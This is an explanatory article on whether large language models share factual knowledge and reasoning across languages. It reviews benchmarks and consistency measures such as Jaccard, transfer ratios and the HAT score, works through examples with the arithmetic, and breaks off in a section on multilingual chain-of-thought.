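# Do language models share facts across languages? Multilingual reasoning, factual recall and conflicting answers

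## What it would mean for languages to share facts

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how text continues. Most current models learn from dozens of languages at once and can write an essay or work through a problem in any of the larger ones, but they may not have the same facts available in each language. Researchers study this as cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages.

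Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", a question about an Indian sports organisation taken from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The model gives the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but often gives a wrong one when asked in Hebrew. Hindi is the source language, in which the model mainly learned the fact, and Hebrew is a target language, meaning another language in which someone asks for it. The cross-lingual gap is the loss of accuracy from the source language to the target language.

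Such cases are common with obscure facts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air 383 questions about such facts, each in twelve languages. The model answered 202 of them correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, and only nine correctly in all twelve.

A model that reasons competently in Hindi, Hebrew and Japanese may draw on one body of facts and put the result into different words, but its fluency does not establish this. If it did share facts across languages, correcting an error in English would correct it in every language. The Kreeda Bharti answers do not rule out shared facts, because the model might hold a single record of the year and fail to reach it from Hebrew. But they do mean that whether the facts are shared needs testing.

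### Where a model keeps a fact

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, taking into account the other tokens available to it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested in *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers, and each hidden state holds 3,072 numbers. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token that could come next.

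Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these calculations. The weights stay the same whatever the language of the question, but the model computes new hidden states for each text. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or search. A closed-book question is one the model must answer this way.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject and object are often entities, meaning named people, places, works or organisations. Because a triple isn't tied to any language, it is easy to generate matching questions from it in different languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,619 triples, with one question per triple in each of 17 languages.

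### Four claims that can come apart

Saying that two languages share a fact can mean that the model's answers agree, that its hidden states are similar, that the same weights store the fact, or that the model runs the same reasoning procedure in both. These meanings are easy to confuse. In *MuBench*, a set of tests in 61 languages, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that low consistency "suggests fragmented cross-lingual representations". Here they draw a conclusion about hidden states from answers. The conclusion may be correct in a given case, but it needs separate evidence.

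A model can give the same answer in two languages while using different weights to produce it in each. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) describe two extremes. A model might keep a separate copy of each fact for every language, or it might keep one copy and express it in whichever language is needed. As long as the separate copies match, asking questions can't reveal which kind of model it is. So they altered a model's weights until it gave a false answer in one language, then asked again in the others. In most of their models, which were all small and are now old, answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic were highly consistent with one another, but the altered answers spread between these languages only to a limited extent.

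Agreement across languages may also have little to do with facts, since a model that answers "false" to every statement is perfectly consistent. *SWORD* (2026) tests whether models reject statements that contain planted errors, and it attributes some of the Qwen3 models' apparent stability across languages to a strong bias toward rejecting statements.

A model can have a shared space, a region where the same meaning has much the same representation in any language, and still give different answers in different languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 2. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model favoured "Ottawa", in English, in its middle layers, but its final output was the Chinese word for Toronto. Across many questions, the hidden states for English and for other languages became similar in the middle layers, with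 a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the example is weak evidence about current models.

A model can store a fact once, in weights that serve every language, and still retrieve it unreliably from some of them. For example, the Hindi question might lead to a single stored record of "1992" while the Hebrew question usually does not. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is consistent with this. It tests facts that are prominent in only one language, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films (Tobias Meister). Of the facts that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in the source language, it got 62.3% right in the others. Naming the source language in the prompt raised that to 70.0%. The language's name may help narrow down a guess, but it does not contain the answer,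 so the weights probably already held some of the missing facts.

Ahmad's team found the reading failure closer to the output. They had Llama 3.2 3B judge claims as true or false and measured how often it ranked a true claim above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Arabic claims, the model scored 0.523, while a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's hidden states, scored 0.871.

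Their toy example shows how that can happen. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the model uses the first to classify claims as true or false. In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so the model classifies them correctly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The second number separates them perfectly, but the model uses the first, which is 4 or 6 for both true and false claims. The probe shows that the content reached the hidden states in Arabic, but not whether the same weights supplied it in both languages.

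Finally, the ability to use a fact can transfer between languages even when the fact itself does not. When Goldman's team put the relevant text into the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%, so the model could find and use a supplied fact in almost any of the twelve languages. This is evidence only about behaviour, because separate internal procedures for each language could produce the same score.

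The most important claim below is about factual grounding, which here means that an answer depends on a correct stored fact. Grounding is shared if the answers in every language depend on the same stored fact.

### Measures of consistency

The simplest measure is agreement, the proportion of questions to which a model gives the same answer in both languages, right or wrong. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* that a model that gets every question wrong in the same way in both languages has full agreement but zero accuracy.

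Some agreement also arises by chance. If a model answers "false" to 90% of true-or-false questions in each of two languages, with no connection between them, its answers will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The standard correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is zero for the model just described. Resck and colleagues use a version of kappa that counts every unusable answer as unique, so it matches no other answer, because discarding such answers would make the model look more consistent than it is.

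A model can give different answers in different languages without making an error. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives the example of a public figure with two nationalities, where a model may favour one in English and the other in Bulgarian. In his samples from four models, answers differed most between languages on people's occupations and least on capital cities.

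Many studies therefore count only correct answers. They usually say a model "knows" a fact in a language if it answers the question correctly in that language. The Jaccard index is the number of facts known in both languages divided by the number known in at least one. It is stricter than agreement because it doesn't count matching wrong answers as shared knowledge. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) used it to compare answers in English with answers in the language each question came from, for 30 languages. The best models of early 2025 averaged 0.46, so of the facts they knew in at least one of the two languages, they knew fewer than half in both.

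A third measure, the share carried over, is the number of facts known in both languages divided by the number known in the first. Unlike the Jaccard index, it depends on which language comes first. Ifergan and colleagues found that a fact known in a language with Cyrillic script had a 40% to 60% chance of being known in one with Latin script, but only a 10% to 20% chance in the other direction. The transfer score of Goldman and colleagues is this fraction with the source language as the first. They warn that a weak model can score well on it. For example, a model that knows only ten facts in Hindi and the same ten in Hebrew scores 100%.

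### One example, worked through

If a model knows 80 of 100 facts in English, 50 in Japanese and 45 in both, it knows 80 + 50 − 45 = 85 in at least one language, so the Jaccard index is 45/85, or 0.53. The share of its English facts that it also knows in Japanese is 45/80, or 0.56. The share of its Japanese facts that it also knows in English is 45/50, or 0.90.

A Jaccard index of 0.53 is not as low as it looks, because with these accuracies it could not have reached 1. Even if the model knew in English every fact it knows in Japanese, the overlap would be 50 and the index 50/80, or 0.63. If knowing a fact in one language had no bearing on knowing it in the other, the expected overlap would be 80% of 50, or 40.

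| Facts known in both languages | Jaccard index | Share carried over, English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the fewest possible) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 40 (expected under independence) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 45 (the example) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 50 (the most possible) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The overlap in the example is halfway between independence and the maximum, but this does not show even a moderate amount of sharing, because some facts are better known than others in every language. Suppose that 50 of the 100 facts are famous and 50 are obscure, and that the model has a separate store of facts for each language. It knows all 50 famous facts and 30 obscure ones in English, and 40 famous and 10 obscure ones in Japanese. If the two stores are unrelated within each group, the expected overlap is 40 famous facts and 6 obscure ones. The total of 46 is one more than in the example, even though the model shares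 nothing between the languages.

Equal accuracy in two languages does not show that a model shares facts between them either. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% in both languages but gets entirely different questions wrong in each. Out of 100 questions, it would answer only 20 correctly in both languages, giving a Jaccard index of 0.20.

Bandarkar and colleagues note that adding languages makes inconsistency more likely for purely statistical reasons. An accuracy close to 50% has the same effect. If a model were right 95% of the time in each of twelve languages and its errors fell at random, it would answer 46% of questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others.

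A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies beside it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to separate the two when comparing prompting methods. It groups pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and measures how often the pairs in each group agree under the old method. If the new method improves only accuracy, those three rates should stay the same. When models reasoned in many languages and the final answer was chosen by vote, agreement rose 6 points more than the change in accuracy predicted. Part of that extra rise may come from the voting itself, which uses the same set of languages whatever language the question is in.

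### The two views

On the fragmented view, language and script partly separate a model's facts, so a model can reason fluently in Japanese yet lack access in that language to a fact it states correctly in English. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at how models answered when documents contradicted them, and inferred a "structurally fragmented cross-lingual latent space". A latent space is the range of possible hidden states.

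The rival view is that a model stores a fact once for all its languages but retrieves it less reliably in some than in others. Piratla and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which the model's answers in a target language mostly vary more around the same answer it gives in the source language.

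## Asking the same factual question in many languages

The simplest way to test the two views is to ask a model the same closed-book question in many languages and compare the answers.

Early tests used fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is ___". X-FACTR, by Jiang and colleagues (2020), covered 23 languages. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) made Multilingual LAMA by translating English test sentences into 53 languages. They used it to test multilingual BERT, a small Google model. The model's accuracy varied by language, and the language of the question biased its guesses. For example, when asked in Italian where something came from, it tended to answer Italy.

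Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) compared a model's whole ranking of the possible answers across languages, not just its first choice. Their measure, RankC, is a weighted average of the overlap between two languages' top answers, their top two, their top three and so on, with each weight about 2.7 times smaller than the one before. With three candidates the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model ranks Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal in English and Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal in Chinese. The top answers differ, but the top two and top three contain the same cities, so the score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the rankings had differed only in second and third place, the score would have been 0.88. Qi's team found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but no more consistent between them.

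The models in these three studies are now far out of date, but researchers still use this kind of test. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses Qi's question set, and *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) introduces a parallel set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages. But agreement across languages on widely known facts is hard to interpret, because a model could have learned them separately in each language.

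### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

Goldman and colleagues designed ECLeKTic to avoid this problem. They sampled 100 Wikipedia articles per language that existed in only one of twelve languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need, such as changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". This left 384 questions, which the team translated into the other eleven languages. One question, from an article found only in the Indonesian Wikipedia, is about the Sarwadharma inscription, a Javanese artifact from 1269.

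The design relies on the likelihood that a model has seen such a fact often in its source language and rarely, if at all, in the others. If it answers correctly in German when the fact appeared only in Indonesian text, knowledge must have transferred between the languages. Goldman's team suggest that the model might store the fact in a form that isn't tied to any language, or might translate internally as it answers. ECLeKTic can't distinguish between the two.

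It also depends on the assumption that a language with no Wikipedia article on a subject has no other text about it, which is only roughly true. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 78.6% of the facts it knew in Hindi to other languages, but only 59.6% on average when Hindi was the target language. One possible reason is that people write a lot about India in English, whether or not the English Wikipedia has an article on the subject. Some questions also give away the answer. One asks which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in. Bremerhaven is a German port, so a model can answer "Germany" in Japanese without knowing anything about the radio station.

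Models don't seem to fail because the facts are obscure. A second set of 964 questions was drawn from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the twelve Wikipedias, and the questions were asked only in the languages without an article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score, the share of facts it knew in the source language that it could also recall in another, was 67.8% on this set and 65.0% on the original.

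### How the scores have moved

When the benchmark launched in February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro did best of eight models, answering correctly in both the source and the target language in 41.6% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.8%, though its transfer score of 67.0% was slightly higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Four small open models scored between 1.6% and 8.7%. In April 2025, Goldman and colleagues reported 52.6% for the new Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a transfer score of 77.0%.

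*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, from June 2026. It tested 20 models, asking each question ten times in each language. Its prompt and marking differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. "Thinking" in the table means the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
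|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 42.7% | 29.4% | 44.9% | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 66.0% | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 65.7% | 52.3% | 68.0% | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2 |
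| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6 |

Even the strongest models in the table are less accurate when the language changes, but that change is not the main cause of their errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 55% of the time in the target languages and 45% of the time in the source language. Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since June, so we can't tell from the table how large the gap is now.

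The last column needs some explanation. Bajpai's team argue that the transfer score rises when a model knows more, even if it is no better at carrying facts between languages. Suppose a model gets a question right six times out of ten in both Hindi and Hebrew. Nothing is lost between the languages, but after a correct Hindi answer, the chance of a correct Hebrew one is still only 60%, and the transfer score counts the other 40% as failed transfer.

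Their alternative is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. For each question, let s be the proportion of correct answers in the source language and t the proportion in the target languages. The HAT score is the slope of the straight line through zero that best predicts t from s. In the example it is 1, or 100 on the scale of the table. Written as sums over all the questions, the two measures have the same numerator:

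transfer score = Σst / Σs

HAT score = Σst / Σs²

Dividing the first by the second gives Σs²/Σs, which is roughly the chance that a model that has answered correctly once in the source language will do so again when asked in that language. This is about 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. So most of the rise in the transfer score between them, from 66% to 78%, reflects more consistent answers when a question is repeated in the same language. The HAT score rose only from 81.7 to 84.6, and the margins of error overlap.

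Bajpai's team conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, but that may be too strong. When they split the models by the date of their training data, the median HAT score was 65 for those from before January 2025 and 75 for the later ones. This doesn't establish steady progress either, because the earlier group contains only open models, several of them very small, while the later group includes Gemini and Claude.

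Larger models transfer facts between languages better, but the gains shrink as size increases. Goldman's team tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to over 70 billion parameters (weights). Larger models kept getting more facts right in both languages, but the transfer score rose by only about seven points beyond 14 billion parameters. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a test in five languages, also found diminishing gains from scale.

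### Transfer within and across scripts

Both ECLeKTic studies found that models transfer facts more easily between languages with the same script. Averaged over the 20 models, the HAT score was 79.1 for target languages that share the source language's script and 61.7 for those that don't. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all its German facts into Indonesian but only 23.5% of its Portuguese facts into Japanese. The German-to-Indonesian result is based on at most 16 questions, but Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, did about as well as the European languages throughout, even though it isn't related to them.

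This might mean that models store facts by script, but shared spelling might be a simpler explanation. The answer to the question about Brad Pitt's German voice is spelled "Tobias Meister" in German, Spanish and Indonesian, so a model that has learned to produce that string after certain names can get it right in all three. In Japanese, it has to produce different characters. A correct answer in a language with the same spelling is therefore weaker evidence of a shared fact than a correct answer in another script.

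### Quiz questions in six European languages

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) uses TriviaRoomQA-Multi, a set of 3,300 questions from a French quiz site, with parallel versions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. All six languages use the Latin script. Each question has four possible answers, and the model's choice is the one to which it gives the highest probability. The paper tests 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

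Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, and between 45% and 47% in the other four languages. The best model, Aya Expanse 32B, ranged from 61% to 69% across languages. Some models varied less, such as Apertus 70B (60% to 67%) and Qwen 3.5 9B (39% to 43%).

For 52% of the questions, on average, a model answered correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Mosolova and Seddah treat this as evidence that models don't always access facts independently of language, but guessing could also produce this result. A model that guessed at random among four answers would be right in some of the six languages and wrong in others for 82% of questions (1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶). A model that shared every fact it knew across all six languages, and guessed the rest independently in each, would have to know 30% of the answers and guess 70% to match the average accuracy of about 48%. Its results would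 then be mixed on 57% of the questions, more than Mosolova and Seddah observed, so the 52% isn't evidence that models fail to share facts. This calculation doesn't prove that they do share them, because real guesses are probably not independent, since a model may favour the same wrong option in every language.

Models trained mainly on one or two languages give better evidence. LLaMmlein 7B, a German-only model, scored 46% in German and 36% to 39% in French, Italian, Spanish and Dutch. Minerva 7B scored 45% in English and 44% in Italian, its two main languages, but no more than 38% in the others. The questions were the same in every language, so these models evidently had some facts that they could not use in the other languages. It is unclear whether they failed to retrieve the facts or to interpret the questions, since they were trained on little text in those languages.

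For 181 questions, at least ten models answered correctly in English but failed in three or more of the other languages. When so many models fail on the same translated question, the fault may lie in the translation as well as in the models.

### Rejecting false statements

Picking the best of four answers is easier than judging a statement on its own, so *SWORD* uses true and false statements, made from 500 Wikidata triples in eight languages. Each triple has four false versions, which replace the subject or the object either at random or with something more plausible. Every name in the triples has a label in all eight languages, so the facts are probably available in each language, and *SWORD* tests consistency more than transfer.

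Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German. When the subject was replaced with a plausible but false alternative, it rejected 56% of the resulting statements in German and only 29% in Korean. Its high score on true statements in Korean came largely from a tendency to accept statements whether or not they were true, since it also accepted 71% of the false ones. Mistral Nemo had a similar weakness, rejecting 74% of these false statements in the European languages and 53% in Japanese.

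The Qwen3 models have the opposite bias, toward rejecting statements. Qwen3 14B accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about equally good in all eight languages, which suggests that large gaps are not inevitable. But it also wrote the sentences, and a model may find its own phrasing easier to judge. The other four models have only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese.

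*SWORD* suggests that script is probably not the main cause of the drop, because Korean and Japanese have different writing systems but showed similar drops. This is not very convincing, since neither language uses the Latin alphabet, and that could be what matters. The paper's early results for Arabic are stronger evidence. Llama did badly there too, but Mistral Nemo did not, so a non-Latin script isn't enough by itself to cause the problem. Differences in training data seem a more likely explanation.

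In 59 of 80 comparisons, models rejected plausible false statements at least as well as those made by random replacement, which are usually nonsense. If the models were checking each statement against what they had stored, the nonsense should be easier to reject. This makes the judgments harder to interpret as tests of stored facts. The researchers suspect that the models respond partly to how familiar a combination of names seems.

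### Errors in translating and marking

A wrong answer caused by a mistranslated question can look exactly like one caused by a missing fact. Goldman's team had people check every translation through English, because annotators for pairs such as Hebrew and Korean are hard to find. Distinctions that English doesn't make could therefore get lost. The *SWORD* team could check Korean and English well, French and Japanese at a conversational level, and the other four languages not at all.

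Marking is another source of error. Free-form answers vary too much for simple text matching, so researchers usually have another model mark them, and that model may mark less accurately in some languages than in others. For this reason, *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model compare each answer with a correct answer in the same language instead of comparing answers across languages.

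Bajpai's team used a majority vote of three models to grade answers. They checked it against a program on the one-fifth of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a date, which a program can mark. In one check the two methods agreed on more than 99.9% of answers. In another, they agreed on more than 93% for most languages but only 72% to 83% for the East Asian ones, which the team attributes to the program's handling of number formats. Years are easy to grade, though. A foreign name with several accepted spellings in Japanese leaves a judge much more room for error, and the gap matters most for names in other scripts.

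### Missing facts and unreached facts

Even when the translation and marking are accurate, a wrong answer in the target language doesn't show which of the two views is correct, or whether the model simply failed to understand the name in the question.

Goldman's team tried other hints on Gemini 2.0 Flash besides naming the source language. Telling the model to use its knowledge from other languages raised the transfer score by only about two points, within the margin of error. Giving it the title of the source article, in the original language, raised the score by more than 13 points, to 75.8%. A title can contain a clue to the answer, but it also gives the model the name in the spelling it learned, which may have been all it needed for some questions.

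The effect of thinking is more informative, because thinking adds nothing to the prompt. When Gemini 3 Flash went from minimal thinking to its default level, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points in the source language and by 8.2 points in the target languages. The larger gain in the target languages suggests that the model already held some of the missing facts and needed more thinking to recall them, since better guessing alone would probably have produced similar gains in both.

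The benefit of thinking before answering fits the view that models share facts across languages but reach them less reliably in some, though it doesn't rule out separate stores. About 95% of the thinking was in English, whatever the language of the question. A model with partly separate stores could therefore benefit too, because it would think in English before looking for the answer, whether the question was in Hindi or Hebrew. Bajpai's team saw no sign that the models translated whole questions into English first, but the thinking was 15% to 19% longer for questions in the target languages. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Flash was still eight points less accurate on those questions.

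## Comparing how reasoning and recall carry over between languages

On the fragmented view, reasoning carries over between languages better than facts do. A test of this has to vary how much the model must recall while keeping the reasoning the same, which closed-book questions alone can't do.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, tried this with four models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all long out of date. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on a few thousand English examples of the task, then tested it in German, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese.

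Some of the tests used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each depend on several facts. One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The dataset also lists the relevant facts: Caesar had three children, Genghis Khan had sixteen, and about one man in 200 today has DNA that geneticists trace to Genghis Khan. Hu's team asked the questions with none, one, two or all of the facts in the prompt. The model only has to combine the facts when the prompt includes them all, but has to recall them first when it includes none.

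To compare languages, the team took the share carried over from English and corrected it for guessing:

transfer ratio = (share carried over − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model answers 80 yes-or-no questions correctly in English and 72 of those correctly in Polish. The share carried over is 0.9 and chance is 0.5, so the transfer ratio is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8.

All four models had a higher transfer ratio in every language when the prompt supplied the facts. In Llama 2, which the team tested in more detail, the ratio fell as the model had to recall more of the facts.

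Even the full list of facts sometimes leaves something out. One StrategyQA question is whether you are likely to find a crucifix in Karachi, and its listed facts include that most Pakistanis are Muslim but not that Karachi is in Pakistan. Hu's team therefore wrote puzzles that require no outside facts, each with four possible answers. Some are sums, such as 11 + 645. Others involve taking a list of words, swapping the second and fifth, and then deleting the second. The logic puzzles use invented names. For example, if Alex is Aurora Vale, and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, then Alex is Omicron Delta.

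On these puzzles, the transfer ratio was often above 90% for seven of the nine languages. The exceptions depended on the model. Llama 2 did badly in Arabic and Hebrew, each of which made up less than 0.005% of its training data. Weak knowledge of the language seems to be the cause, because a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in Hebrew reached a ratio of over 95%. The language of the fine-tuning examples made little difference.

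### Lucky guesses in the transfer ratio

The StrategyQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transfer ratio corrects for lucky guesses in the target language but not in English. Suppose a model shares everything it knows between English and German and guesses the rest independently in each. When it isn't given the facts, it knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses 30 more correctly in English. In German, it gets the same 40 right, but only about 15 of the 30 it guessed correctly in English. It carries over 55 of 70 correct answers, and correcting for guesses in German gives a transfer ratio of 0.57 instead of 1.

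If supplying the facts lets the model work out 80 answers instead of 40, it will get 90 right in English and 85 of those right in German. The ratio is now 0.89, although in both cases every answer the model worked out carried over between the languages. Models without the facts presumably guess more, so at least part of the drop that Hu's team measured may be unrelated to language.

The same problem makes the puzzle result more impressive. The team chose the amount of fine-tuning so that Llama 2 would reach at least 85% accuracy. At exactly 85% on four-option puzzles, a model that shared everything it had learned across languages and guessed on the remaining puzzles would have a transfer ratio of only 94%, so ratios above 90% are close to complete transfer.

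### Hidden states and neurons

Hu's team also compared Llama 2's hidden states at the end of the same question in different languages, and counted how many neurons were active in every language. A neuron here is a single unit within a layer, and the team counted it as active if its value passed a set threshold. If 100 neurons are active in each of two languages and 60 are active in both, the overlap is 60%.

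Both measures were higher for the puzzles than for factual questions such as who sings a particular song. The difference was largest in layers 6 to 25 of the 32-layer model. Fine-tuning on puzzles increased the similarity between languages further, but fine-tuning on factual questions did not. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the model uses similar neurons for reasoning in every language but stores knowledge in different neurons for different languages.

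The measurements fit this hypothesis but don't prove it. A neuron that is active during a question about a singer may be processing the spelling of the name rather than storing the answer. Overlap would also be low if the model had one shared record of the singer but couldn't retrieve it in some languages. Overlap may be higher for the puzzles partly because their text varies less between languages, since a sum contains the same numbers in any language. Hu's team acknowledge that they compared overall patterns without identifying the neurons that hold particular facts. Ifergan's team tested storage more directly by altering the weights.

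### Harder puzzles

The puzzles in the 2024 experiment were short, and small differences in reasoning may not show up until a task has many steps. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) uses five types of puzzle that a program can generate at any length. In one, the solver tracks a merchant's wealth through a shuffled list of transactions. In another, the solver moves between rooms using a series of keys and names the final room. In a variant of this puzzle, the moves are random and the solver names the eight most likely final rooms. In the other two, the solver finds the shortest chain of friends between two people and ranks players from their match results.

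Jain's team tested four models on puzzles in English and six other languages, with 50 puzzles per language at each of 20 difficulty levels. Every person and room has a code such as A1234, so the models don't have to handle names in different scripts. Native speakers checked the few sentence templates used in each puzzle.

Every model was almost perfect in every language on the easiest puzzles, and accuracy collapsed in every language on the hardest. The gaps between languages appeared on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. For Gemini 3 Flash, the table gives the gap in percentage points between English and each other language at the difficulty level where the two are furthest apart. A negative figure means the model did better in the other language.

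| Puzzle | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Tamil | Telugu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 9 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 19 | −2 |
| Rooms and keys | 30 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 45 | 28 |
| Random rooms | 6 | 5 | −4 | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| Chain of friends | 7 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Ranking players | 30 | 27 | 19 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

Gaps of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The larger ones overstate the typical difference, because the measure uses the difficulty level with the widest gap. But a gap of 53 points on a puzzle that requires no outside facts is hard to reconcile with near-perfect transfer of reasoning. The pattern also varied by model. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest gaps on average, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 was 25 points better in Chinese than in English at finding chains of friends.

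These results may be compatible with those of Hu's team, because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time in English and 99.8% of the time in Hindi, and one mistake spoils the answer. After ten steps, it is right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Hindi. After 600 steps, the figures are 55% and 30%. After 5,000, both are below 1%. A model could therefore use almost the same procedure in both languages and still show a large gap in accuracy on puzzles of intermediate length.

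Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, found differences in much shorter tasks. They had each of three small models, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, play games against itself, with each side receiving the game in a different language. If language made no difference, each side would win equally often, but English was strongest on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. The gap varied greatly between games and was largest in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, and smallest in a simple form of poker.

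Their results for Nim make it harder to separate reasoning from recall. In Nim, players take objects from piles, and a known formula gives the winning move. Qwen3 4B and Ministral 3 3B mentioned the formula much less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in other languages. Most of the mentions in those two languages came from the few games in which the model switched to Latin script partway through its reasoning. The prompt gave all the facts about the game, but playing well still depended on remembering a method. Some apparent failures of reasoning in other languages may therefore be failures of recall.

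Models can also answer less accurately when the facts they need are supplied in several languages. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on English questions that required combining two, three or four documents, discarding any that a model could answer with one document missing. When at least one document was in another language, the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 56.1 to 50.8 with two documents and from 40.5 to 30.9 with four.

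### Failing to understand the question

A model that reasons equally well in two languages can still do worse in one because it misunderstands the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that reason, mostly in English, before answering. The researchers inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue.

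On school-level mathematics, this raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili, but only from 88.0% to 89.6% in German. Across ten languages and five models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with how well the models could translate the language into English.

Kang's team concludes that most of the gap comes from failures of understanding, which seems right for languages like Swahili. But the model was reasoning in English, so the experiment doesn't show how well it can reason in Swahili.

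Misreading might also explain some of the gaps in XLGoBench, since a model that misreads one of several hundred transactions will get the wrong total. The models usually thought in English there too, while quoting parts of the puzzle in its original language. Jain's team suggest that switching between the two languages could cause mistakes. Translating the whole puzzle first might avoid this, but none of the models did so consistently. The team found no clear link between the gaps and how long the models thought.

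### Thinking in different languages

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language a model thinks in matters. They made models think in the language of the question by writing the first words of the thinking for them. They then inserted the thinking a model had written in one language after the same question in another language.

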